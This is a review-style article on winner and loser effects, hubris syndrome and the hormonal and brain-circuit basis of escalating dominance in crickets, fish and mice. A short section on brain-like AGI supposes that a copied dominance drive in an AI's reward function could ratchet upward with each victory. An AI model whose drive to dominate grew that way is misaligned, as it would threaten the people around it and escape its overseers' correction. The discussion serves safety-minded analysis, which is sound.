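# Winner effects, hubris syndrome and whether winning makes dominance escalate

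## What winner effects, hubris syndrome and feedback loops are

The winner effect occurs when winning a contest makes an individual more likely to win later ones, or more ready to fight. Biologists have reported it in insects, fish and mammals. Hubris syndrome is a proposed disorder of people who hold great power for years and become overconfident, reckless and contemptuous of advice. Writers on both subjects have described a feedback loop in which dominance leads to more dominance. If winning makes a creature more domineering, and being more domineering helps it win, what stops the process? This question has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence because some researchers are considering machines with drives modelled on human ones.

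### Winning, losing and dominance

Researchers define the "winner effect" more or less broadly. In the narrow sense, according to Smith and Dukas (2024) in *Winner and Loser Effects and Social Rank in Humans*, a contestant that has won is more likely to win its next contest against a new opponent. The opponent has to be new because an old one may give way simply from remembering its defeat. A broader definition counts any increase in aggressive behaviour after a win, whether or not more victories follow. Smith and Dukas go further and include every trait that changes after a contest. The loser effect is a fall in the chance of winning, or in readiness to fight, caused by losing.

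The narrow and loose senses do not always apply together, since an animal may pick more fights without winning more of them. An animal's dominance drive is its readiness to start, escalate and persist in contests for control over others. For dominance to rise in a loop, this drive must increase and the increase must lead to further wins.

Dominance here means getting one's way in conflicts because others yield to force or threat. The other way to gain high rank is prestige, where people defer freely to someone whose skill or knowledge they admire. Among animals, rank depends mostly on physical formidability, the ability to win a fight. For human rank, Smith and Dukas list social convention, attractiveness, competence and social skill as well as formidability. A person can also rank high in one setting and low in another, as a leading concert pianist may be the worst player in an amateur hockey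 team. Smith and Dukas also cite a 2019 study by Redhead and colleagues in which formidability raised people's rank in a new group at first but no longer did so after 16 weeks. A person can therefore win a great deal and rise far in rank without becoming more dominant in this sense.

*Combat behaviors predictive of fight outcome in Gromphadorhina portentosa*, a 2026 paper on fighting in a species of cockroach, sets out two hypotheses for why a win might affect later fights. Under the self-assessment hypothesis, the winner raises its estimate of its own fighting ability. Under the social-cue hypothesis, the winner gives off a signal, for instance in its behaviour or scent, that discourages rivals from committing to a fight. In people, self-attribution bias further raises self-assessment after a win. This is the habit of crediting one's successes to ability and one's failures to bad luck or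 other people. A gambler or investor on a lucky run may therefore gain confidence that his skill doesn't justify.

Both effects can be useful to an animal. Fighting takes time and risks injury, so an animal that has just learned it is probably weak is better off avoiding the next fight, while one that is probably strong gains by showing its strength. Smith and Dukas suggest in *Adaptive significance of winner and loser effects* that a winner's assertive behaviour may deter opponents. That is the second half of the feedback loop, in which domineering behaviour helps an animal win. It also means that a stronger winner effect need not bring more violence. Researchers noted as early as the 1940s that experience reduces fighting, because losers hold back and potential challengers decide not to fight.

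### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a neurologist and former British foreign secretary, and Jonathan Davidson proposed hubris syndrome as a medical category in 2009, with a list of 14 criteria. They held that the syndrome is acquired, so the symptoms must appear after the person gains power. Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, keeps that requirement and redefines the condition as a personality change that follows great power or overwhelming success. He requires grandiosity and at least one sign of poor restraint, such as recklessness or a lack of planning. He excludes arrogant leaders who still plan carefully, on the ground that they do little harm.

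The syndrome resembles narcissistic personality disorder except in its timing, since the disorder begins in adolescence or early adulthood. Selten argues that most people with the syndrome must have functioned well before it began, because it is hard to win elections while showing open contempt for people. That is plausible, though ambitious politicians may also hide their contempt until they no longer need to. Neither of the main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM and the World Health Organization's ICD, includes the syndrome. Selten knows of no study that has systematically followed its course, and he expects people with the syndrome to refuse to take part in research.

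Smith and Dukas suggest that winner effects might help explain the abuse of power, among other things, but this is still a conjecture. Researchers typically test for winner effects in the next contest, often soon after the first, while hubris syndrome is supposed to build up over years in office. A resemblance between the two does not show that the same process produces both.

### Why a winning streak proves nothing

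Strong contestants would win repeatedly even if winning had no effect on them, so repeated wins alone do not show a winner effect. Statisticians call this problem selection bias. A researcher who picks past winners also picks the better fighters.

A simple example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that three fish differ in strength, the stronger fish always wins, and experience changes nothing. Two of them fight, and the winner then meets the third. The winner loses this second fight only if the third fish is the strongest of the three, which has a one-in-three chance. Past winners will therefore win two-thirds of their next fights even without a winner effect. If the winner of one pair instead meets the loser of another pair, the past winner will win five times in six.

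Many experimenters had let evenly matched animals fight, labelled them winners and losers afterwards, and then looked for a success rate above one-half in the next round. Bégin, Beaugrand and Zayan (1996), in *Selecting dominants and subordinates at conflict outcome can confound the effects of prior dominance...*, proved mathematically that this method can confound the results, and confirmed it with a simulation. They concluded that past winners must beat inexperienced opponents in at least two-thirds of fights, rather than one-half, to show a winner effect, and that past losers must win less than one-third to show a loser effect. When past winners fight past losers, the winners must win more than 83% of the time.

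Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random which animals win the first contest. Bakker and colleagues (1989) did this with male sticklebacks, in an experiment described in Smith and Dukas's review. A male stickleback defends his home tank, so the researchers gave a fish a win by putting an intruder in his tank, or a loss by putting him in another male's tank. Each fish then met an inexperienced male of his own size in a tank new to both. Of the previous winners, 65% won again, while all of the previous losers lost again. Random assignment had spread the strong fish across both groups, so each group would have been expected to win half its contests if the earlier result had no effect. Compared with that baseline, the loser effect was very large and the winner effect was modest.

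Smith and Dukas (2024), in *Winner and loser effects in humans*, applied the same logic to students. They told players of the shooting game Overwatch that they would face two other participants in turn, but the opponents were computer programs. In the first round, the program was easy for half of the players and hard for the others, so assigned winners finished about 21 eliminations ahead on average and assigned losers about 20 behind. In the second round, everyone met an opponent of moderate difficulty, adjusted only for their experience of such games. Among the 219 players in the analysis, the assigned winners scored higher, with a conventionally small effect size of 0.25. In a parallel experiment, the researchers gave 166 people easy or hard reading tests and told them that they had placed in the top or bottom tenth. The gap on the next test was smaller, with an effect size of 0.16.

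Random assignment rules out differences in strength, even temporary ones, as the reason winners do better in the next round. Controlling for an athlete's ranking cannot do this, because a good night's sleep or a recent change in training may help someone win two matches in a row. Even with random assignment, an easy first round may leave a person less tired than a hard one. Neither experiment on students had a neutral group, so the whole gap could also have come from losers doing worse while winners stayed the same. This matters because the feedback loop of dominance requires winning to improve later performance.

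Researchers can't always stage a win, because they need a way to choose a reliably weak opponent. For most flies of the family studied in *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly*, nobody knows what predicts the outcome of a fight, so the researchers had to let the insects sort themselves into winners and losers. Staged wins also have a drawback, which is that an animal may learn less from an easy contest than from a hard one. *Winner–loser effects overrule aggressiveness during the early stages of contests between pigs* argues for keeping some evenly matched fights, which tend to be longer and more intense.

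In *Winner and loser effects*, Yan, Smith and colleagues (2024) pooled 168 effect sizes from six broad groups of animals and found that past winners win about two-thirds of their later fights, while past losers lose about two-thirds. Differences in strength alone could produce the figure for winners. But the pool included experiments that randomly assigned animals to win or lose, and their results did not differ significantly from the rest. If selection explained the whole effect, past winners in the randomised experiments should have won about half their later fights, and the analysis would probably have detected a gap that large. The effect therefore appears real, although the lack of a significant difference is weaker support than a direct demonstration. Yan and colleagues still advise against letting animals select themselves as winners and losers.

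### Feedback, gain, ratchets and setpoints

In a positive feedback loop, a change causes more change in the same direction. In a crowded restaurant, for example, people at one table may raise their voices to be heard, so the next table has to speak up, which makes the noise louder for the first table. "Positive" refers to the direction of the change and doesn't mean the change is good.

Positive feedback can level off instead of running away. Voices also drop during lulls in the talk, so how loud the room gets depends on the loop's gain, which is how much each round of speaking up adds compared with how much fades before the next. Suppose each round adds two notches of loudness and half of all the extra loudness fades in each lull. The room is two notches above normal after the first round, three after the second and three and a half after the third, and it never gets past four. At four notches,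 each lull removes exactly what the next round adds. This is the setpoint, the level at which the noise stops rising because opposing forces balance the push.

Now suppose that nobody ever lowers their voice again. The volume still rises two notches per round, so it goes to two, four, six, then eight, and stops rising only when people can't shout any louder. A loop in which every round adds something and nothing brings it back down is a ratchet. Someone who measured only the first round couldn't tell the two restaurants apart.

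Much of the evidence on winner effects measures the first round of feedback. *Winner and Loser Effects*, a book chapter on contests across the animal kingdom, describes the hormonal changes after a victory as positive feedback that increases motivation. Even if that is right, the gain of the feedback loop also depends on how quickly the effects fade. A few animal studies have timed the decay of winner and loser effects, but Smith and Dukas found in their review that no one had done so in people. Some of these effects are easy to undo. A male cricket that has lost a fight normally avoids the next one, but Hofmann and Stevenson (2000) found that ten minutes of flying abolished the loser effect.

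Defeat can also bring a winner back down. An animal that wins two-thirds of its fights has less than one chance in three of winning three in a row, and each loss brings a loser effect that counteracts earlier gains. People may have less of this protection. Smith and Dukas point out that parents, coaches and employers tend to give winners more resources, which gives them an advantage in the next contest. They predict that observers dividing a fixed sum would favour even people who had won by chance, and they propose an experiment to test this.

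### Brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Brain-like AGI would learn in the way the human brain does. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The first is a large learning system, chiefly the cortex, which starts out knowing almost nothing and learns about the world and builds skills from experience. The second is a set of evolved circuits deep in the brain, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply innate drives such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. In a machine, a reward function would take the place of these drives. This code scores what happens to the agent, and the learning system works out how to get higher scores.

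The division is contested. Byrnes acknowledges that many evolutionary psychologists think the cortex has specialised abilities built in. He also distinguishes brain-like AGI from today's large language models, which he says get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation.

Byrnes holds that all human desires, including compassion and the wish for justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function, and that learning alone will not produce them. He notes that if the reward in MuZero, a game-playing program, were fixed at zero, the program would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. Programmers of a brain-like AGI could write any reward function they liked, and the wrong one would produce an agent indifferent to whether people live or die. Nobody knows which reward function is the right one. The human one has at least produced many people who care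 about one another, which is the main reason someone might copy human social drives into a machine.

A designer who copied the brain circuits behind kindness might also copy the drive for dominance if they did not know which circuits could safely be left out. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate parenting and sociability, and others that coordinate aggression. One region, the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus (VMHvl), drives attack in mice. Byrnes expects the human hypothalamus to be organised in a similar way.

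A winner effect could arise in either part of such an agent. The learning system might learn that threats work and use them more often, while the underlying drive stayed the same. Or the drive itself might change. Byrnes stresses that the brain's innate circuits, like most computer programs, contain quantities that experience can alter, and his software example is a line of code that adds one to a stored number. If a copied circuit did this to the dominance drive after every victory, and no other code lowered it, the drive could only increase.

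## How winning changes the behaviour and hormones of animals

Winning can make dominance escalate only if it changes the animal in a way that lasts until the next contest. To test this, biologists stage a win, as Bakker and colleagues did with sticklebacks. After minutes or days, they pair the winner with a fresh opponent of similar strength. They usually compare winners with animals that were handled but did not fight.

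Oyegbile and Marler (2005), in *Winning fights elevates testosterone levels in California mice and enhances future ability*, used a demanding version of this test. California mice live in pairs and defend a territory all year round. The researchers randomly assigned 40 males to have zero, one, two or three wins, ten per group. To stage a win, they put a smaller, mildly sedated intruder that had lost before into the male's home cage. The wins came two days apart. Two days after the last one, every male faced a fully alert, larger stranger that had won a fight the day before. Only the males with three earlier wins beat this opponent significantly more often than the males with none. With ten males per group, the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit from one or two wins.

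Among residents that won the final fight, those with one earlier win attacked sooner than those with none, but a second or third win did not make them attack any sooner. Their opponents froze sooner when the resident had three earlier wins than when he had one or two. Residents with more wins also did less biting, chasing and wrestling in total. Selection may explain part of this, since a male who beats a larger rival without any practice is probably unusually fierce. It is also possible that experienced males need less fighting to win, perhaps because of a posture, call or scent that the researchers did not measure.

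### Fighting without winning, and winning without fighting

Comparing mice that have won three fights with mice that were only handled does not separate the effect of winning from the effect of fighting. Rillich and Stevenson (2011), in *Winning Fights Induces Hyperaggression via the Action of the Biogenic Amine Octopamine*, separated the two effects in crickets.

Researchers first ran knockout tournaments between male crickets of equal weight. Cricket fights escalate through fixed stages, from fencing with the antennae to spreading and locking the jaws and finally to grappling. When the rounds were five minutes apart, the median fight lasted 6 seconds in the first round, 8 in the second and 11 in the third, and by the third round nearly all fights reached the grappling stage. A tournament selects the toughest crickets, which could by itself make later fights escalate further. But when the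 rounds were 20 minutes apart, the selection was the same and the fights did not escalate from round to round. The recent wins must therefore have caused the escalation, and their effect had gone within 20 minutes.

Another of their results is less convincing. Past winners won 73% of 49 fights against inexperienced crickets, hardly more than the two-thirds that Bégin and colleagues calculated they would win because of differences in strength alone.

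Rillich and Stevenson then gave some crickets two wins without a fight, by pairing them with beaten males that fled at once. They let other crickets fight twice but separated them after four seconds, before either had won. Both groups later fought about twice as long as inexperienced crickets, with medians of 10 and 11 seconds compared with 4.5. The crickets with easy wins also escalated further than the inexperienced ones, though not significantly further than those whose fights had been cut short. Some of the apparent winner effect may therefore be caused by fighting rather than winning.

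Both kinds of experience may work through octopamine, a chemical messenger that does much the same job in insects as noradrenaline in vertebrates. Crickets injected with epinastine, which blocks octopamine receptors, no longer escalated from round to round. Drugs that block the receptors for dopamine and for tyramine, a related chemical, made no difference. Yet octopamine in a cricket's blood rises almost fivefold after a fight whether it has won or lost, so the rise alone does not distinguish winners from losers. Rillich and Stevenson suggest that physical exertion and some rewarding part of winning both activate the octopamine system.

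### How long the effects last

Twenty minutes is shorter than earlier estimates for crickets, which ranged from one to six hours. Rillich and Stevenson cite about an hour for jumping spiders and sunfish, and two to six days for rodents. The effect in Oyegbile and Marler's mice must have lasted at least two days, the gap between the last staged win and the test. It may have lasted six days, because the mice seemed to need all three wins.

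The effect lasts even longer in mosquitofish. In *Does losing reduce the tendency to engage with rivals to reach mates?*, Zang, Chung and colleagues (2024) paired males of equal size, then housed one with a smaller companion and the other with a larger one for 24 hours, to make the first a winner and the second a loser. Each male could then reach a group of females only by swimming down a corridor past a clear cylinder. Winners were more likely than losers to set out and to reach the females when the cylinder held a larger rival, but not when it was empty or held a juvenile. A week later, this gap had not detectably shrunk.

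With only 23 pairs tested at each time point, a modest decline could have gone undetected. The experiment also had no neutral group, so the lasting change may have been in the losers. The males spent the week alone, with no new contests to alter what they had learned from the first. Zang and colleagues doubt that the result applies in the wild, where mosquitofish constantly meet rivals.

They also cite *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence*, in which Lan and Hsu (2011) found an effect in mangrove killifish that persisted for over a month. Lan and Hsu staged 480 contests between fish with known histories. Fish that had lost a month earlier were slower to display and attack than fish that had won. The month-old result did not by itself affect who won, as one would expect if both fish in a pair shared the same history. But a win or loss on the previous day changed behaviour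 more in fish that had lost a month before than in fish that had won, so a new win added less to the feedback loop for fish with an old win than for fish with an old loss.

One explanation for such differences in duration is that animals should keep information only while it is useful. Earley, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Winner and loser effects are modulated by hormonal states*, point out that the individuals in a killifish population change quickly. In a small field study, only two of 14 marked fish were among the 81 fish caught over the next five days. A fish may still learn something about its own strength from a month-old fight, but little about the rivals now around it. For the same reason, Zang and colleagues had expected mosquitofish, which live short lives in crowded water, to lose the effect quickly, but they did not.

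Recent fights also affect an animal's behaviour more than older ones. In *The winner and loser effect*, Hsu and Wolf (2001) found that an animal's latest contest influenced every fighting behaviour they examined. The contest before that influenced only its tendency to open with an attack and its likelihood of escalating to a physical fight.

The amount of winning experience may matter too. A cricket's win takes seconds, while the mosquitofish spent a day with a weaker companion. In killifish, the effects of several contests add up, but those of a single contest become undetectable after two to four days. The underlying biology presumably also limits how long the effects last, since a burst of octopamine passes quickly while changes in hormone receptors or in the connections between nerve cells can outlast it. The experiments differ in species, amount of experience and measure all at once,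 so they can't show which of these factors matters most.

### Whether losing matters more than winning

An analysis by Yan and colleagues found that winning and losing have about equally strong effects on average, although biologists have generally held that losing has a larger and longer effect. An earlier, smaller meta-analysis by Rutte, Taborsky and Brinkhof in 2006 had found a larger effect for losing. In that study, a past win nearly doubled an animal's chances in the next contest, while a past loss cut them to less than a fifth.

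Species vary widely around the average. A cricket's winner effect fades within minutes, but a defeat depresses its aggression for hours. Earley and colleagues gave 270 killifish three wins, three losses or no contests, and then matched each with an inexperienced opponent of its own size. Losses made the fish less aggressive and less likely to win. Wins made them more aggressive, but the rise in their chance of winning was not statistically significant.

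Hsu and Wolf found the opposite asymmetry in the later stages of a contest. Past wins made an animal more likely to retaliate and to escalate, while past losses had no detectable effect on either. But 59 of their 153 animals retreated as soon as an opponent challenged them, so fewer fights reached the stages where an effect of losing could appear. Some species may show neither a winner effect nor a loser effect. *Effects of age and experience on contest behavior in the burying beetle* reported that the larger male tended to win and that the result of a male's first contest did not influence his second.

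In species where the effects of losing last longer than those of winning, such as crickets, a single defeat could cancel the benefit of several victories. An animal of such a species would have to win repeatedly at short intervals for its aggression to build up.

### The testosterone loop

In vertebrates, the leading candidate for what links one win to the next is testosterone, the best known of the androgens, or male sex hormones. John Wingfield and colleagues proposed the challenge hypothesis in 1990 to explain why androgen levels vary so much between species and seasons. In this hypothesis, males have a low baseline outside the breeding season, a higher one during it, and a physiological maximum that they reach briefly when a rival challenges them. High androgen levels can interfere with caring for young and shorten a male's life, so males benefit from raising them only when necessary.

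In a related idea, the sociologist Allan Mazur's biosocial model, androgens and status form a positive feedback loop. As Oliveira and Oliveira (2014) explain in *Androgen modulation of social decision-making mechanisms in the brain*, the model holds that androgens make an individual seek status, winning status raises its androgens, and losing lowers them. Combined with the challenge hypothesis, the model implies a ceiling, because an animal whose androgens are at their physiological maximum cannot raise them further.

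Wingfield (2005) noted that in virtually all cases testosterone rises after an animal has responded aggressively to an intruder, when it seems too late to help. Oyegbile and Marler proposed that the surge prepares the animal for its next fight. They took blood 45 minutes after the final contest and found that winning mice with three earlier wins had more testosterone than those with one or none. This fits the idea but doesn't establish it, because the surge they measured came too late to help the mice win that contest, and they took no samples after the earlier, staged wins.

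To separate the effect of the testosterone surge from that of winning, Fuxjager, Oyegbile and Marler (2011), in *Independent and Additive Contributions of Postvictory Testosterone and Social Experience*, castrated 65 male California mice and gave each an implant that kept testosterone at a normal adult level but prevented any surge. Some of the mice then won three fights in their home cages on successive days, while the researchers only handled the others. Half an hour after each session, the researchers injected each mouse with either salt water or testosterone. The testosterone injection produced a brief pulse like the natural one. All the mice then faced a larger opponent that had recently won a fight.

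The share of these fights won was highest among mice that had both the wins and the testosterone pulses, and lowest among mice that had neither. Mice that had only the wins or only the pulses fell in between, and differed significantly from both of those groups. Winning and testosterone therefore each had an effect, and the effects appeared to add up.

The testosterone surge may act mainly on the dominance drive, while the experience of winning can improve a male's results without strengthening that drive. The mice that received testosterone attacked sooner than the control group, whether or not they had won before. Males that won without a surge still drew more submissive behaviour from their opponents with each attack. In an earlier experiment by Trainor and colleagues (2004), castrated males that won fights without a surge did not become more aggressive.

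The next step in the proposed loop is an increase in androgen receptors, through which testosterone acts on cells. Rieger, Fuxjager and colleagues, in *Behavioral and Neuroendocrine Plasticity in the Form of Winner and Loser Effects*, review the evidence from California mice, much of it their own. Males that win fights in their home cage have more androgen receptors afterwards in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral tegmental area, two brain regions involved in reward. This could make the next testosterone surge more effective and fighting more rewarding. Rieger and colleagues present this last step as speculation.

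Males must win at home to get the full effect. Those that won in an unfamiliar cage had no testosterone surge and later fought no better than inexperienced residents. The white-footed mouse, a close relative that does not defend territories, ordinarily has neither the surge nor the winner effect, but testosterone injections after its victories produce a winner effect. In these mice, at least, the loop between winning and testosterone seems to help a male defend his territory, not make him more domineering elsewhere.

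Work on cichlid fish also supports a role for androgens. Oliveira and colleagues (2009) gave fish that had won a first contest a drug that blocks androgens. Winners normally won about 90% of their next contests, but the treated winners won only about half, as expected by chance. Winners in this species evidently need androgens to keep winning, but the result doesn't show that they need a surge, because the drug also blocks the testosterone that was there before the fight. The mouse experiment is better evidence on that point, since every animal in it had the same baseline testosterone.

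### Animals that do not fit the loop

In other species, winning changes behaviour without the expected change in hormones. Earley and colleagues collected hormones from the water around their killifish before and after the staged contests. Three wins or three losses had no significant effect on the fish's levels of testosterone, 11-ketotestosterone (a potent fish androgen), oestradiol or the stress hormone cortisol. However, fish that started with low levels of androgens and cortisol responded more strongly and for longer to recent contests, especially defeats.

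Most mangrove killifish are hermaphrodites, which might need to keep their androgens steady to protect their ovarian tissue. Li, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Sexual phenotype drives variation in endocrine responses to social challenge*, therefore compared them with genetically identical males. After a fight, 11-ketotestosterone rose sharply in the males but not in the hermaphrodites, so the lack of a hormone response in Earley's experiment may be specific to hermaphrodites. But the hormone rose as much in males that lost as in males that won, so the rise alone can't explain why winners and losers later behave differently. Earley and colleagues suggest that the number of receptors might change while the amount of hormone stays the same.

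Similar exceptions occur in mammals and birds. Hirschenhauser (2013) cites an experiment on guinea pigs in which testosterone rose more in residents than in intruders, whichever of them won. Male California mice also have testosterone surges after meeting females, so a surge does not always follow a win, even in the species that fits the loop best. Pappano and Beehner (2014), in *Harem-holding males do not rise to the challenge*, note that in more than half of the bird species studied, testosterone rises in the breeding season but not in response to a staged intrusion. In a few species, it falls while the bird is highly aggressive.

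Pappano and Beehner's six-year study of geladas, a monkey of the Ethiopian highlands, shows why seasonal figures can mislead. Males that hold harems generally had more testosterone than bachelors, but bachelors had more in the months when they most often try to take over harems. Testosterone still rose in both groups around fights. Seasonal figures alone would have hidden the harem-holders' response to fights, though they were needed to show that these males had less testosterone than their challengers in the takeover months.

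Insects have no testosterone. Some biologists had proposed that juvenile hormone plays the same role in them, but Rillich and Stevenson report that neither removing the glands that secrete it nor supplying extra hormone changed how aggressively insects behaved. The winner effect in crickets depends on octopamine instead. A winner effect can therefore exist without testosterone, though testosterone is a well-supported mechanism for it in California mice and a few other vertebrates.

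## How past victories alter the brain

A testosterone surge is brief, but a mouse that has won can fight differently for days, presumably because winning causes some lasting change in its brain. The best-studied candidate is a change in synapses, the junctions across which nerve cells pass signals to one another. When the cells on both sides of a synapse are repeatedly active together, the synapse can strengthen, so that the same signal has a larger effect on the receiving cell from then on. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation.

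Researchers have traced the effects of winning in mice to two main pathways. One runs from the thalamus to the prefrontal cortex and affects whether a mouse stands its ground. The other runs from the amygdala to the VMHvl, the part of the hypothalamus that drives attack, and affects how readily a mouse fights.

### From the thalamus to the prefrontal cortex

The evidence on standing one's ground comes from the tube test. Two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends and meet in the middle, where neither can pass. The mouse that backs out loses. Researchers can rank the mice in a cage by testing every pair over several days.

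Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance*, recorded from nerve cells in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, while mice competed in the tube. Some of these cells became more active when a mouse pushed or resisted. Neuroscience News' *A Neural Switch for Becoming Alpha Male* reports that within hours of the researchers silencing them with a drug, the mice pushed less often and for less time, and retreated more. The researchers then activated the cells using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen nerve cells respond to light. With the light on, mice won 90% of contests against opponents that had previously dominated them. Their anxiety and ability to move did not change.

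The next day, the mice competed without the light. Those that had won more than six contests with its help all kept their new rank, while most of those with fewer than five assisted wins fell back to their old one. The experimenters had chosen which mice would win, so these mice did not rise because they were already stronger. But mice with more assisted wins had also received more stimulation, so the number of wins alone can't show whether the winning or the stimulation made the new rank last.

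Zhou and colleagues also used patterns of light to directly strengthen or weaken the synapses that carry input to the prefrontal cortex from the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. This produced lasting changes in the mice's rank. The same circuit carried dominance over from one kind of contest to another, so the mice had gained more than skill at the tube test.

The gain in rank faded overnight after five wins but lasted after seven, perhaps because a mouse that had risen far enough could keep the feedback loop going by winning unaided. These results don't show that the drive to dominate kept growing, since a mouse at the top of its cage can't rise any further in the tube test, whatever is happening in its brain.

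In *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit*, Nelson, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found a parallel route from the same part of the thalamus. They put male mice that had never met in groups of three or four, let them confront one another in their home cages for about a week, and then ranked them using the tube test. In top-ranked males, cells in the mediodorsal thalamus fired more readily and received stronger excitatory signals from another part of the frontal cortex. In lower-ranked males, the thalamus received stronger inhibitory signals. The active thalamus of a top-ranked mouse excites the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex but inhibits part of the anterior cingulate cortex, and Nelson and colleagues suggest that this inhibition may reduce the mouse's sense of threat.

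When the researchers activated the thalamic cells with a drug, the lowest-ranked mice won more contests while the drug lasted, but the top-ranked mice did no better. There may be a limit to the circuit's effect, or the top-ranked mice may just have had no room to improve because they already won nearly every contest.

Nelson and colleagues also destroyed the mediodorsal thalamus in whole groups of mice. If the mice lost it before they met, their group never settled into a stable order, but groups that lost it after forming one kept their order about as well as mice given sham surgery. This counts against the idea that synapses in the thalamus hold the memory of past wins. Once a hierarchy is established, other parts of the brain must hold enough of that memory to preserve the hierarchy.

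A mouse's rank also depends on its opponents. When Nelson and colleagues dabbed urine from top-ranked males onto bottom-ranked ones, the bottom-ranked mice did better in 66% of trials. This supports the social-cue hypothesis, in which a winner gives off a signal that discourages rivals. *Glutamatergic projections from the substantia nigra pars reticulata to the dorsal raphe*, published in March 2026, reports a similar hint from a preliminary experiment. The researchers used light to silence cells in a midbrain region, which made a mouse sit still and compete less actively, yet its opponent eventually backed out. They suspect the opponent was responding to earlier contests, or that the mouse still smelled as it had before.

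### From the amygdala to the attack region

Stefanos Stagkourakis and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) showed in 2020 that winning fights alters the hypothalamus in male mice. Fighting is innate in these animals, and biologists had long regarded the hypothalamus as a source of instinct that experience did little to change. After several victories in succession, which researchers call aggression training, the mice attacked sooner and for longer and ignored their opponents' signals of submission, according to Caltech's *How Aggression Leads to More Aggression*.

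After this training, the synapses that carry signals into the ventromedial hypothalamus from the border between the amygdala and the hippocampus showed signs of long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in their strength. The receiving cells had also grown many more dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which a nerve cell receives signals. This showed only that the brain and the behaviour changed together, so the researchers prevented the potentiation in some mice during the same training. Those mice did not become more aggressive. The strengthening therefore helps cause the rise in aggression, though other parts of the brain probably change as well, according to Caltech's account.

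Although all the mice were genetically identical, about a quarter of the males never attacked, and training had no effect on them. On average, these males had less testosterone than their aggressive brothers. When the researchers gave them extra testosterone, they began to attack and their synapses strengthened. The hormone may act directly on the synapses, but it may also have led the mice to fight, which itself strengthens the synapses.

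### Ten days of winning

Stagkourakis and colleagues found more spontaneous signalling between cells in the hypothalamus of winning mice, but Dayu Lin's team at New York University saw no such increase in the same region. Lin's team resolved the conflict in a 2024 paper in *Cell* by studying mice after different numbers of wins.

NYU's description of the study's data, *Artificial Triggering of the Plasticity Cascade in VMHvl Cells Enhances Aggression*, sets out the method. Each day, the researchers put a docile male mouse into the home cage of a male that lived alone and left them together for ten minutes. The resident won if he attacked and the intruder fled or adopted a submissive posture. The final analysis included only residents that attacked and won consistently, so the results describe what winning does to mice already inclined to attack.

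The mice won on one, five or ten consecutive days, and those with more wins attacked sooner and for longer. As The Transmitter's *Synaptic changes shape winning mice into bullies* reports, three changes in the VMHvl accompanied this, on different schedules:

- The input from the posterior amygdala strengthened as the wins accumulated.
- Connections among neighbouring cells within the VMHvl increased at first and then disappeared. The density of dendritic spines was above normal after one day and five days of winning but back to normal after ten. Spontaneous signalling was also higher after five days and normal after ten.
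- The cells themselves became more excitable only after a long run of wins. The ten-day winners also kept a larger number of mushroom spines, a broad type that has room for more receptors and may hold a strong connection in place.

In mice that had won for five days, Lin's team found the same increase in signalling as Stagkourakis and colleagues, but it had gone by the tenth day. The laboratories had disagreed because the increase was temporary and easy to miss.

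The mice's behaviour also changed over this period. After ten days of winning, they attacked strangers sooner than opponents they knew, which mice with fewer wins did not do. They were still just as aggressive after a week alone. Lin says aggression had by then become a trait of the animal. She suggests that this is a sensible way to learn, because ten wins in a row are good evidence of fighting ability, whereas one may be luck.

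To test whether one change led to the next, the researchers used light to activate the posterior amygdala and the VMHvl together, imitating the circuit's activity after a victory. This strengthened the connection between the two regions, temporarily increased the number of spines, and made the mice more aggressive, even though they had not won. Blocking activity in the circuit during real wins prevented the later changes, including the growth of mushroom spines. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of one-day and ten-day winners because it doesn't depend on which mice won.

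The results are mixed evidence for the feedback loop. Some of the early changes reverse while the mouse is still winning, so the brain does not change by the same amount after every victory. But the changes that replace them seem to last longer, and a week without fighting did not undo the increase in aggression. The experiment stopped after ten days, so Lin's results can't show whether the late changes level off. Other researchers have described pathological aggression after 20 days of wins.

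### Whether the circuit needs testosterone

When Lin's team artificially strengthened the amygdala's input to the VMHvl, the mice became more aggressive without any rise in testosterone. The Transmitter presents this as evidence against the challenge hypothesis, the idea that males' androgen levels rise when rivals challenge them. The result also seems at first to conflict with the 2020 experiment, in which extra testosterone made peaceful mice fight.

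The two findings are compatible if the circuit needs a certain amount of testosterone to learn, but not a fresh surge each time. The peaceful males in the 2020 study may have been below that level until the injections raised them above it. Lin's mice already had enough. The experiment by Fuxjager and colleagues fits this reading, since their mice benefited from winning even without a surge, and benefited more with one.

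However, Lin's team measured testosterone after stimulating the mice with a laser rather than after the mice had won a contest. Real victories might still raise the hormone by another route. Lin suspects that testosterone after a win affects other behaviour, such as a willingness to explore unfamiliar or dangerous places.

### Dopamine and the first fights

Neither pathway explains how the brain registers that a fight went well. Hsu and colleagues think the winner effect is probably a form of learning from reward, and dopamine is the chemical messenger most closely associated with such learning. SciTechDaily's *Winning Rewires the Brain* (2025) describes experiments in which Lin's laboratory raised or blocked the activity of dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area, one of the reward regions where California mice gain androgen receptors after winning.

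The results depended on fighting experience. Inexperienced males attacked for twice as long when the researchers boosted the dopamine cells, and did not fight at all when the researchers blocked them. In experienced males, neither treatment changed how long the attacks lasted. The pattern was the same when the researchers altered dopamine release only in the lateral septum, a region that regulates aggression. Without dopamine release there, inexperienced males never learned to fight, but experienced males still fought. *Dopamine modulation of aggression*, a review from the same laboratory, explains how the septum can promote attack. The upper part of the septum inhibits the lower part, which normally restrains the attack cells in the VMHvl, so activity in the upper part makes those cells more active.

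The burst of dopamine in the septum was largest on the day a mouse first chose to attack, and it shrank as the mouse gained experience. If the mouse learns to fight through this burst, each further win should increase its aggression less, making aggression more likely to level off than to keep escalating. The mouse would remain aggressive, because by then its aggression no longer depends on dopamine.

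### What losing changes

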